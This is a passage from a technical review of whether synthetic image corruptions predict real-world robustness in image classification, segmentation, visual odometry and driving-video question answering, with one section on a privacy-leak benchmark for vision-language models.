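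More data did not always help. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on parts of ImageNet, with as little as one thirty-second of the images or one eighth of the categories. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness stayed the same. This suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the amount, although the experiment didn't test training sets larger than ImageNet, where size might start to matter. The later finding that extra data of the same kind didn't increase CLIP's advantage supports the same conclusion.

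A few augmentations did help on one natural set, YTBB-Robust. Training on JPEG-compressed images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on single frames from that set by 6.3 points, with an effective robustness of 5.4 points. This may be because online video is also compressed. The benefit didn't extend to the other natural sets.

### Renditions and real blur

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the claim that such treatments don't help on real data. They built four new test sets to test four hypotheses: that robustness improves with larger networks, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image), varied augmentation, and pretraining on larger datasets.

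The best known is ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. The researchers searched for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", mostly on Flickr. Paid workers picked out the correct matches, and graduate students checked them. ImageNet's makers had told their workers to collect only photographs, so renditions differ from the images used to train a network on ImageNet.

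Hendrycks and colleagues built another set to check ImageNet-C directly. They searched Flickr for category names with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 categories, so that they could compare a network's errors on these photographs with its errors on ImageNet-C's four artificial blurs.

The table gives error rates for seven of the ten networks tested on both blur sets. All except the ResNet-152 are versions of ResNet-50. Clean error is for the 200 categories in ImageNet-R.

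| Network or training | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | Artificial blur error (%) | Real blur error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Pretraining on the full ImageNet | 7.0 | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 58 | 54.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
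| Training against attacks | 25.1 | 68.6 | 74 | 71.6 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error on renditions by nearly 11 percentage points and left clean error almost unchanged, so better clean accuracy can't explain the gain. This is strong evidence that augmentation can help with at least one natural shift.

Artificial blur also ranked the ten networks much as real blur did, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Because the test used only 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which makes the middle of the ranking uncertain. But the best and worst networks were clearly the same on both tests.

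The size of the gains carried over less well. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced error by 20 points on artificial blur but only 7 on real blur. Pretraining reduced it by 6 points on artificial blur and 4 on real blur. AugMix alone beat pretraining by 5 points on artificial blur, but the two were practically tied on real blur. The artificial test exaggerated the benefit of training on images that resemble the test images, as expected from the earlier comparison of augmentations with test corruptions.

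There was no such benefit on Hendrycks and colleagues' other two sets. One contains Google Street View images of shopfronts, which a network has to sort into 20 types of business. A ResNet-50 trained on shopfronts in the US, Mexico and Canada was wrong on 27.2% of new images from those countries and 56.7% of images from France. AugMix reduced the error in France only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shops differ in architecture and design, and blurring or recolouring a photograph doesn't reproduce those differences. The last set varies the size, viewpoint and visibility of clothes in fashion photographs. Several methods raised scores on it, but mostly by about as much as on ordinary test photographs.

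Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method helps with every shift, which fits their evidence better than their claim that the results on renditions and blur are a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. That claim is too broad to rest on one corruption type and one change of style, especially when the same study found little benefit on images of French streets.

### The same gains in a second analysis

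Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their comparison and also found large gains. With DeepAugment and AugMix, effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 10.2 points for a ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network. DeepAugment had no such benefit on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two groups therefore agree that augmentation improves accuracy on renditions and disagree mainly about how far this result generalises.

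Some results on renditions are hard to interpret for other reasons. Networks pretrained on Instagram did far better still, and one network's error on ImageNet-R fell from 57.5% to 24.2%. But people post drawings and toys on Instagram, so renditions may not have been a shift for those networks. Training against attacks also helped some networks. One had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and was 5.7 points more accurate there than the same network without that training, although the attack-trained ResNet-50 in the table did worse than an ordinary one.

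Taori and colleagues also compared DeepAugment with training on corruptions from the test itself. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 14.2 points, while another trained on four of the benchmark's corruptions had 13.3. Augmentation alone can therefore produce a score as high as training on part of the test.

### How clean accuracy produces a correlation

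Studies of synthetic and natural shifts often compare raw accuracy. The two accuracies nearly always correlate strongly, because a better classifier tends to do better on every kind of image.

Four hypothetical classifiers illustrate the effect. Suppose that ordinary models with 60% clean accuracy are right on 20% of corrupted images and 40% of photographs from a new source, and that those with 80% clean accuracy are right on 50% of the corrupted images and 70% of the new photographs. Each of the four classifiers scores two percentage points above or below these expected figures.

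| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | Accuracy on natural shift (%) | Effective robustness, corruptions | Effective robustness, natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 22 | 42 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | 60 | 18 | 38 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 80 | 52 | 68 | +2 | −2 |
| 4 | 80 | 48 | 72 | −2 | +2 |

The correlation between the two raw accuracies is 0.98. Yet effective robustness to corruptions doesn't predict effective robustness to the natural shift, since the correlation between those two columns is exactly zero. Classifiers 1 and 3 both do better than expected on corruptions, but only classifier 1 does so on the photographs.

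Comparing how much accuracy each classifier loses doesn't solve the problem. The four classifiers lose 38, 42, 28 and 32 points under corruption, and 18, 22, 12 and 8 points under the natural shift. The correlation between the two sets of losses is still 0.86, because in this example the more accurate classifiers lose less on both tests.

Accuracy under the shift is still what matters to someone choosing a classifier, but developers already know the clean accuracy. In the example, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on the natural shift to within two points, and the corruption score doesn't improve that prediction.

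This confusion has affected published results. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* reported correlations of about 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and robustness in video. Taori and colleagues corrected for clean accuracy and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. They attribute the difference partly to that correction and partly to having checked their video frames more carefully.

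Researchers still report raw accuracy. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) describes a test-time adaptation method for CLIP. The method beat its strongest rival by 0.7 to 1.7 points on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the paper concludes that its robustness extends beyond synthetic corruptions. These results are useful evidence for the method, but the model adapts to natural images during these tests, so its success doesn't show that a corruption score would have predicted it.

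### Which models and which photographs

Clean accuracy can't explain the agreement between artificial and real blur, because nine of the ten networks had similar clean accuracy. The choice of models and photographs also affects the result.

On ImageNet-R, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and to renditions was 0.35 across the models that Taori and colleagues pooled. It rose to 0.76 among models given robustness treatments other than adversarial training. A few adversarially trained networks weakened the overall correlation because they did very well on renditions for their clean accuracy but not equally well on corruptions. Only one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten networks was adversarially trained.

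The choice of natural test set matters at least as much. Video frames often contain blur, which is the same kind of change as the synthetic blur in ImageNet-C, whereas ObjectNet's rotated objects and unusual rooms have no counterpart there.

Clean accuracy predicts ordinary models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Few other models differ from this prediction by more than two points, and chance errors on 10,000 photographs can be about half a point. Effective robustness varies so little on ImageNetV2 that no synthetic test could predict much of the variation. The correlation of 0.24 is therefore good evidence that corruption training doesn't help on ImageNetV2, but weaker evidence about natural shifts on which effective robustness varies more.

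The main results can now be compared directly.

| Source | Models | Natural test | Measure | Correlation with corruption scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | All but ordinary models | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | 0.24 |
| Taori and colleagues | All but ordinary models | ObjectNet | Effective robustness | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Taori and colleagues | All but ordinary models | Single video frames | Effective robustness | 0.5 to 0.6 |
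| Taori and colleagues | Treatments other than attack training | ImageNet-R | Effective robustness | 0.76 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten networks, mostly ResNet-50 | Real blurry photographs | Raw error | About 0.95 (by rank, blurs only) |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Models that label street scenes | Real bad weather and darkness | Raw score | Very strong |

The highest figures come from raw scores on natural tests that closely match the corruptions, and the lowest come from effective robustness on photographs that differ in other ways. Laugros and colleagues found that ImageNet-C counts noise and blur several times over, which adds to the mismatch because an average weighted towards those corruptions can hide a better predictor such as brightness.

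Severity can also change the result. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers on seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption and found that their ranking changed from level to level. Scores averaged over severities may therefore correlate differently with accuracy on natural shifts than scores on mild corruption alone, which may be closer to what cameras usually produce.

### 172 pairs of datasets

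All these natural tests use ImageNet categories. Wenzel and colleagues asked whether the findings hold when developers adapt a network to another task. They took networks of nine designs, already trained on ImageNet, and trained more than 31,000 versions on datasets of drawings, wildlife, satellite images, car interiors and other subjects. They tested each version on new images from its own dataset, on copies of those images with 17 types of corruption, and on related datasets with the same categories. The related datasets gave 172 pairs of training data and naturally shifted test data.

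Accuracy on shifted data did not always follow a line. Wenzel and colleagues describe four patterns:

- In some pairs, such as training on clip art and testing on sketches, more accurate models were also more accurate after the shift.
- In others, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, models with nearly the same clean accuracy differed greatly after the shift.
- Sometimes every model failed after the shift, whatever its clean accuracy.
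- Sometimes there was no clear relationship, as between two wildlife cameras.

They never found a pair in which greater clean accuracy systematically went with lower accuracy after the shift.

To find the best predictor, Wenzel and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each measure and error on the shifted data, averaged over tasks. Among measures that need only one dataset, clean error had the highest correlation. Error on corrupted images also had a high correlation, but mostly because it is closely related to clean error. When they corrected for clean accuracy, much as effective robustness does, corruption scores added little to the prediction.

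The most useful measure was accuracy on other naturally shifted datasets for the same task. It predicted accuracy on a new shift better than clean error did, and still added information after the correction. This supports the common-robustness assumption for some natural shifts, although the shifts in one task often resemble each other. For example, a network trained on photographs that classifies clip art and paintings accurately has a good chance of classifying sketches accurately too. It is therefore worth collecting some real shifted data, even though synthetic corruptions are meant to avoid that expense.

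The one clear exception was calibration. A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, it is right on 80% of the images about which it is 80% confident. Calibration on corrupted images predicted calibration on naturally shifted images considerably better than calibration on clean images did. A developer without shifted data could therefore use corruptions to check whether a model's confidence is likely to become misleading, even if corruptions are little help in predicting how many mistakes it will make.

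These results are averages, and corruptions were more informative in some tasks than in others. Corruptions predicted more when models were trained on artificial images and tested on real ones than in the reverse case. Most of the networks differed in design and training settings, and the study added only AugMix and one other augmentation scheme. A study with more methods aimed at corruptions might find more variation that clean accuracy doesn't explain.

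The gap between constructed and natural tests persists in more recent models. Jeon and colleagues found in 2025 that large general-purpose models did well on datasets with controlled shifts but were often less effective on those with real shifts. However, the controlled shifts were changes in attributes such as shape and colour, not ImageNet-C's corruptions.

### Photographing the same images again

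Natural test sets usually change the objects as well as the image quality, which makes it hard to tell whether artificial corruptions imitate real ones poorly. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, kept the objects the same. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed them again with the lamps on or off and with different camera settings. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 images with real changes in exposure, noise and focus.

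In one experiment, adding AugMix and DeepAugment to the simple colour augmentations used to fine-tune a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the recaptured photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training partly on real recaptures raised accuracy on new recaptures to 55.8%, compared with 49.6% for a network trained without any colour augmentation. On ImageNet-C, it raised accuracy only from 51.0% to 51.8%.

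Baek and colleagues say that the first result contradicts earlier claims for AugMix and DeepAugment. But they fine-tuned on only about 1,000 original images, far fewer than the earlier studies used. They also tested a released ResNet-50 trained with both methods from the start. It scored 61.4% on the recaptures, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They list the released network as pretrained on a larger collection, so its lead may not come from augmentation. They also acknowledge that a photograph of a screen lacks the shadows and reflections of a real object.

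Testers can also use recaptured images to study which images a given model will get wrong, rather than which model will do best. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 44 classifiers, including recent large ones, in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. They applied nine corruptions at two severities to images that also appear in ImageNet-ES and in a similar collection of photographed prints. For each image that a model classified correctly when clean, they averaged the probability the model gave to the right answer across the 18 corrupted copies, and treated images with a low average as risky.

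Checking the 20% of images ranked riskiest using the corruptions found 67% of the failures under mild screen recaptures and 45% under mild print recaptures, compared with an expected 20% for images picked at random. Checking the images whose clean versions gave the lowest model confidence found 58% and 36%, so the corruptions added information that the clean images lacked. The corruptions also did better than 18 ordinary rotations, crops and similar changes, which found 60% and 37%.

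Most of the scores' predictive value disappeared when Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another from the same category, so the information was largely specific to each image. The scores were also informative only for mild changes. On the most extreme print recaptures, they were hardly better than guessing at predicting which images a model would get wrong.

This doesn't contradict Wenzel and colleagues. A model may easily misclassify a photograph because the object is small or its outline is faint, and both artificial and real distortion can expose that weakness. But knowing which photographs one model is likely to get wrong when they are distorted doesn't show whether another model will make fewer mistakes overall. When Wei and colleagues used summaries of the same corruption results to predict whole models' performance, whether the summaries helped depended on what they were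 used to predict and what they were compared with.

### A ranking that changes on ImageNet-C

A small experiment shows how much the choice of measure still matters. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) compared three ways to train a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet categories. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its *attention maps* record how much each patch draws on the others. One group of networks started with all the internal settings of a trained teacher network. A second started from random settings but learned to copy the teacher's attention maps. A third learned from scratch without the teacher.

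Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy under a shift divided by clean accuracy. Ponnock calls this ratio effective robustness, but Taori and colleagues define that term differently. The natural score is the average over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Natural shifts (ratio) | ImageNet-C (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from the teacher's settings | 89.0–89.3 | 0.491–0.496 | 0.755 (one run) |
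| Copied attention maps, full training | 87.9–88.5 | 0.485–0.490 | 0.707–0.712 |
| From scratch | 84.6–85.0 | 0.417–0.420 | 0.722 (one run) |

The networks trained from scratch were clearly the least robust on natural shifts, but on ImageNet-C, the one Ponnock tested was more robust than all three networks that had copied attention maps. Ponnock doesn't try to explain the reversal and warns that it is based on only one run from scratch and one from the teacher's settings.

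Dividing by clean accuracy seems to be part of the explanation. Multiplying the ratios by clean accuracy gives approximate ImageNet-C accuracies of 67% for the network that started from the teacher's settings, 62% to 63% for those that copied attention, and 61% for the one trained from scratch. The order by raw accuracy is therefore the same as on the natural shifts. The network trained from scratch loses a smaller share of its accuracy to corruption but still makes more mistakes on corrupted images.

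The length of training had an even larger effect. Ponnock ended training automatically when clean accuracy stopped improving, and three runs that differed only in their random starting point ended up to 145 epochs (passes through the training data) apart. When Ponnock let the shortest run finish its full schedule, its ratio rose from 0.645 to 0.707 on ImageNet-C and from 0.437 to 0.490 on natural shifts. The increase on ImageNet-C is at least four times the lead of the network trained from scratch.

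## Do synthetic tests pick the right system for real conditions?

Developers of driving and robotic systems need to know whether the system that did best in artificial snow will also do best in real snow, how often it will fail there, and whether training on artificial snow would help.

### Error size, ranking and training

A synthetic test can pick the better system even if it misjudges the error rates, and it can estimate the error rates well but pick the worse system. Suppose that two pedestrian detectors miss 20% and 30% of pedestrians in artificial fog, but 4% and 7% in real fog. The test greatly overestimates both error rates but picks the better detector. Suppose that two other detectors miss 20% and 22% in artificial fog, but 21% and 19% in real fog. The test comes within three points of both real error rates but picks the worse detector.

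Most studies report a correlation between synthetic and real scores, which is mainly evidence about ranking. If every detector missed exactly five times as many pedestrians in artificial fog as in real fog, the correlation would be 1, even though the synthetic test would overstate every error rate.

Even if artificial fog is a poor way to rank detectors, training on it may still teach a detector to rely less on faint detail and so make fewer errors in real fog.

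### Street scenes in snow, fog and darkness

Agnihotri and colleagues compared artificial and real conditions in *semantic segmentation*, in which a model labels every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. All their models had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in and around Germany. The researchers scored each model on Cityscapes photographs altered with the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, all at severity 3, and on ACDC, which has photographs of similar streets in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

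The main score was the *mean intersection over union*, which is the average of a ratio over all kinds of object. The ratio for each kind is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If cars cover 100 pixels and the model labels 100 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, the ratio for cars is 80 / 120, or about 0.67.

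| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Chance of ranking two models correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 77 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59 |

The last column is calculated from the published correlations, assuming that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution. The chance of ranking two randomly chosen models correctly is then ½ + arcsin(r)/π. Someone who chose between two models by their average corruption score would be right about three times in four, but someone who used artificial fog to choose a model for real fog would be right only slightly more than half the time.

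Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to photograph such conditions. That may be reasonable for a first comparison of many models, but their own results for fog and night are evidence against it for anyone specifically interested in those conditions.

How realistic a corruption looks seems to be a poor guide to its usefulness. Artificial snow had the highest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it doesn't look much like real snow. Frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may affect models similarly.

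Alternatively, frost may simply be better at separating good models from bad ones. These are raw scores for designs from 2015 to 2023, which differ greatly in quality, so better models may do better on both tests. Clean scores are probably not the whole explanation, since *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger comparison that included 76 segmentation models, found only "some correlation" between a model's clean score and its score on the corruption that hurt it most. But Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well clean scores alone predict the results on ACDC.

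### Corruptions that take distance into account

One likely reason for the weak result on fog is that ImageNet-C's algorithm ignores distance. Real fog hides a distant building long before it hides the car in front. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

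I(x) = R(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β·d(x)).

Here R(x) is the original colour of pixel x, A is the light scattered by the fog, d(x) is the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows, and β sets the thickness of the fog. With β at 0.02 per metre, 82% of the light from an object 10 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 14% from an object 100 metres away.

The algorithm uses the same information for other effects. To imitate a lens focused on the foreground, it divides the scene into layers by distance and blurs the furthest layers most. To create motion blur, it turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moves an imaginary camera through them and combines the views, so near objects smear more than distant ones. With a full model of a room, it can add a lamp that casts shadows, or move the camera until a plant hides part of the fridge.

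Most photographs don't record how far away objects are, but another network can estimate the distances. Kar and colleagues compared corruptions made from estimated distances with corruptions made from true ones, and found that a model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79.

To check realism, Kar and colleagues changed the focus of 200 images with their own method and with Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, and ImageNet-C's nearest equivalent, defocus blur, matched After Effects noticeably less well. Kar and colleagues explain that they compared two kinds of artificial image because labelled photographs with real corruptions are expensive and scarce. For the same reason, they could not test directly whether their corruptions predict performance in real conditions.

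The new corruptions sometimes change how training methods compare. On ImageNet-C, a network trained with ANT, which uses noise designed to fool the network, had a lower mean corruption error than one trained with AugMix. The two were about equal on the version of ImageNet with three-dimensional corruptions.

### Following a moving camera

A car or robot can work out its path from video by tracking how the scene shifts between frames. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) tested three programs that do this with a single camera. ORB-SLAM2 follows distinctive points that it finds using hand-written rules. The other two use neural networks. DPVO follows small patches of the image and corrects only its recent estimates, while DROID-SLAM compares whole images and can correct the entire path.

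The researchers took one drive from KITTI, a collection of driving videos, and made 115 corrupted versions of it. They used 13 of the ordinary image corruptions, seven "geometry-aware" ones that follow the approach of Kar and colleagues, and three compound corruptions that combined two effects, each at five severities. They measured error as the typical (root-mean-square) distance in metres between the camera's estimated and true positions, after shifting, turning and scaling the estimated path to best fit the true one.

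| Corruptions | Comparisons | DPVO more accurate | DROID-SLAM more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image corruptions | 43 | 30 | 13 |
| Geometry-aware | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Compound | 15 | 1 | 14 |

A developer who used only the ordinary corruptions would probably have chosen DPVO, and one who used the geometry-aware ones would certainly have chosen DROID-SLAM. Thomas and colleagues attribute the reversal to how closely each set imitates real conditions.

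Distance can't be the whole reason, though. Low light and the grain a camera produces at high sensitivity, two of the seven geometry-aware corruptions, don't use distance in the collection by Kar and colleagues, yet DROID-SLAM was more accurate on those too. The sets also contain different effects. Only the first includes brightness and contrast, on which DPVO did better at every severity tested. The choice of effects may therefore matter as much as how an algorithm produces them.

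Thomas and colleagues used recordings from 4Seasons, a collection of drives in different weather, to represent real conditions. They compared three of these recordings with the compound corruptions, averaged over severities. The table shows how much smaller DROID-SLAM's error was than DPVO's, so a negative number means DPVO was more accurate.

| Real condition | Compound corruption | DROID-SLAM's lead, synthetic (m) | DROID-SLAM's lead, real (m) |
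|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | Rain with contrast | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Winter morning | Fog with contrast | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Cloudy evening | Brightness with contrast | 5.5 | −10.9 |

The compound corruptions gave the right order in two of the three conditions. This is weak support for using them to choose a system, because DROID-SLAM ranked first under them every time. A developer who always chose DROID-SLAM without testing would have been right just as often.

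Each condition has only one real recording and one run of each program, and each recording follows a different route from the KITTI drive. Even on clean KITTI videos, DPVO was much more accurate than DROID-SLAM on one route and less accurate on another, so the reversal in the evening may be due to the route as much as the light. Thomas and colleagues also point out that changing the brightness of a whole picture does not reproduce headlights, uneven lighting, automatic exposure or the camera's own noise.

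No synthetic setting predicted the size of the real error. Within the synthetic tests, severity did not reliably predict difficulty either. For example, DROID-SLAM's error in artificial rain fell from 111.9 metres at the lowest severity to 87.9 metres at the highest.

A ranking by average error would also have hidden the most obvious difference between the three programs. ORB-SLAM2 often returned no usable path, succeeding in 37 of 63 attempts with ordinary corruptions, 15 of 23 with geometry-aware ones and 10 of 15 with compound ones. The two neural programs always returned a path, but on the geometry-aware and compound corruptions it was often off by more than 100 metres. A car can notice that it has lost its position and fall back on other sensors, but it may not notice that a smooth path is wrong. The best program therefore depends partly on which other sensors the car has, which neither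 synthetic nor real error scores reflect.

Thomas and colleagues recommend using easily generated image corruptions to screen for weaknesses, more realistic corruptions to study particular causes, and real recordings to check the conclusion.

### Answering questions about driving videos

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of real recordings. It tests vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about videos. The synthetic part has 10,841 distorted videos, about 3,000 of them driving scenes with artificial rain, snow, fog or darkness. The real part has 572 videos of driving in such conditions. Each video comes with three questions, ranging from basic (such as whether the car stopped for a red light) to demanding (such as how many vehicles passed and in what order).

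He et al. emphasise that rankings can reverse. MiniCPM-V 4.5 was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2 in all four kinds of artificial driving conditions, but less accurate in all four real ones. In the table, each model's figure for clean videos is its accuracy on distorted videos plus the accuracy it lost to the distortion.

| Condition | MiniCPM-V, clean (%) | Cosmos, clean (%) | MiniCPM-V, synthetic (%) | Cosmos, synthetic (%) | MiniCPM-V, real (%) | Cosmos, real (%) |
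|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 71.7 | 70.1 | 64.3 | 60.8 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Snow | 71.3 | 68.1 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 67.6 | 71.9 |
| Night | 70.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 | 63.1 | 69.3 | 74.3 |
| Fog | 71.8 | 70.2 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 74.3 | 86.3 |

MiniCPM-V's half-point lead in artificial fog could easily be chance, but the reversal as a whole is too consistent to be. MiniCPM-V was already ahead on the clean copies of the same videos, so poor imitation of the weather isn't obviously the cause. The synthetic driving videos all come from a collection about traffic accidents, while the real ones come from other sources and have different questions. Cosmos-Reason2 may be better at the scenes or questions in the real set. He et al. acknowledge that the reversal reflects a broader shift than weather alone.

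A pair of models chosen because their order reverses is also weak evidence of how often reversals happen. Across all 23 models that He and colleagues ran on both parts, the rank correlation between average accuracy in the four artificial conditions and overall accuracy on real videos is about 0.87, calculated from the published tables. Roughly 85% of the 253 possible pairs of models are in the same order on both. The synthetic test is therefore much better at ranking models than the example suggests.

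The artificial weather contributes almost nothing to this success. Accuracy on the clean copies of the same videos also has a rank correlation of about 0.87 with accuracy in real conditions, and the models' order is nearly the same on the clean and distorted copies (0.98). A developer who wanted only to rank these models could have asked the same questions about the clean copies.

That might not hold for models with similar clean accuracy. These 23 models range from 0.8 billion to 125 billion parameters, and their accuracy on the synthetic driving videos ranges from 49% to 77%.

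The synthetic scores predicted the real error rates poorly. All 23 models were 2 to 15 points more accurate on the real videos than in the artificial driving conditions. The two tests use different questions, so this doesn't mean that real weather is easier. The real videos also have no clear-weather copies, so nobody can calculate how much the weather reduced accuracy.

The choice of questions can also change which system looks best, even on real videos. Kimi K3 had the highest overall accuracy of the models with publicly available weights, at 85.4%, followed by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 83.2%. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did better on the basic questions, with 89.5% to Kimi K3's 86.7%. He and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to rate each question's relevance to safety from 0 to 100, and the basic questions averaged 73.0, compared with 51.5 for the hardest ones. Someone choosing a system to recognise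 red lights might therefore reasonably prefer Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, despite its lower overall accuracy.

### Training on artificial conditions

He and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 30,924 questions about their distorted videos and then tested it on the real ones. Its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, averaged over three training runs. It improved in every condition, by 5.5 points in rain, 4.5 at night, 4.1 in snow and 2.8 in fog. The trained model was more accurate than Qwen3.6-27B, a model three times its size.

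Training on artificial data can clearly help a model with real driving videos, even though tests on such data sometimes rank two models wrongly. It is less clear that the distortions cause the improvement. Training on thousands of questions also gives a model practice with this kind of question and answer, and He and colleagues report no model trained on the clean copies for comparison. Most of the improvement on basic and intermediate questions came from the first 3,000 training questions. This is consistent with the model quickly learning what kind of answers the questions require, though it might also learn to cope with rain that fast.

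Their experiments with training settings are a stronger reason for caution about synthetic scores. They varied the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and the number of passes through the training questions. Synthetic accuracy in the table was measured on questions held back from training.

| Learning rate | Passes | Synthetic accuracy (%) | Real accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
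| High | Half | 85.7 | 77.8 |
| High | Two | 87.4 | 75.0 |
| Low | Two | 87.3 | 81.8 |

Developers most often use synthetic scores to choose between versions of their own model. Here, a developer who kept the version with the highest synthetic accuracy would have chosen the one in the second row, which is less accurate on real videos than the model was before any training. The second and third versions are nearly tied on the synthetic test but almost 7 points apart on the real one. The model's real accuracy fell as it fitted the artificial conditions more closely, which He and colleagues describe as consistent with overfitting.

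Kar and colleagues had less success with real images. They trained a model to estimate which way each surface in a picture faces, first with ImageNet-C's corruptions and then with their own added. In the table, lower errors are better. The last column uses ordinary photographs from the internet, and its errors are angles, so they can't be compared with those in the other columns.

| Training | ImageNet-C corruptions | Three-dimensional corruptions | After Effects images | Internet photographs |
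|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruptions | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
| ImageNet-C's corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| Both kinds | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Training with both kinds reduced the error on every artificial test, by more than a third on the After Effects images. On internet photographs, the error was slightly higher than after training without any corruptions. Kar and colleagues present this as a success, because the model became more robust without getting worse on clean photographs. They also tried the model on real YouTube videos and judged its output to be better, but those videos have no correct answers to measure it against. Their figures therefore don't show whether the training helps in real blur or darkness.

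Training on artificial changes can also do harm. In experiments by Wiles and colleagues, random colour changes did so on tissue slides. The colour of a stained sample may carry information about the diagnosis, and random changes would train a model to ignore it.

### A safeguard that failed only on artificial images

Developers also use artificial images to decide whether a remedy works. In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models read out personal details, such as passwords and phone numbers, that appear in a picture. The researchers generated 500 pictures of sticky notes from scratch instead of distorting photographs, so these are synthetic images rather than synthetic corruptions, but they raise the same question about what the results predict.

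The test on real images used 25 screenshots of emails, forms, chats, identity cards and similar material. A second run of both tests added a safeguard, a standing instruction to protect personal information. The table shows how often each model gave the details in full.

| Model | Synthetic, no safeguard (%) | Synthetic, safeguard (%) | Real, no safeguard (%) | Real, safeguard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
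| Claude 4 | 74.4 | 2.2 | 44.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.6 | 60.6 | 50.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2 | 0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Grok-4 | 20.4 | 0 | 16.0 | 0 |

The synthetic test gave the correct result about the safeguard for three of the models, but newer versions have since replaced all three. For Gemini 3 Flash, the safeguard appeared useless in the synthetic test but stopped every leak on the real images. It also worked when Wang and colleagues gave the same model the details as plain text. They conclude that something about the sticky-note design made the safeguard fail. A developer with only the synthetic results might have discarded a safeguard that works on most of what users upload.

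Without the safeguard, the models ranked in the same order on both sets, except that Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Flash swapped places. With so few real images, the 6-point difference between those two is weak evidence that one leaks less than the other. The synthetic test overstated leakage for all four models, most of all for Claude 4.

The small test on real images could also mislead. Gemini 3 Flash leaked nothing in 24 usable images, but this is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 14%. Its failure on sticky notes still counts, because a person could easily make and upload such images. A developer with only the 24 real images would have believed that the safeguard always worked.

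## Added noise and real noise in speech and text

Speech and text researchers also have to choose between artificial and real distortions. Speech researchers have made an unusually direct comparison of the two by recording people in noisy places and then simulating noisy recordings of the same sentences.

### Mixing noise into clean recordings

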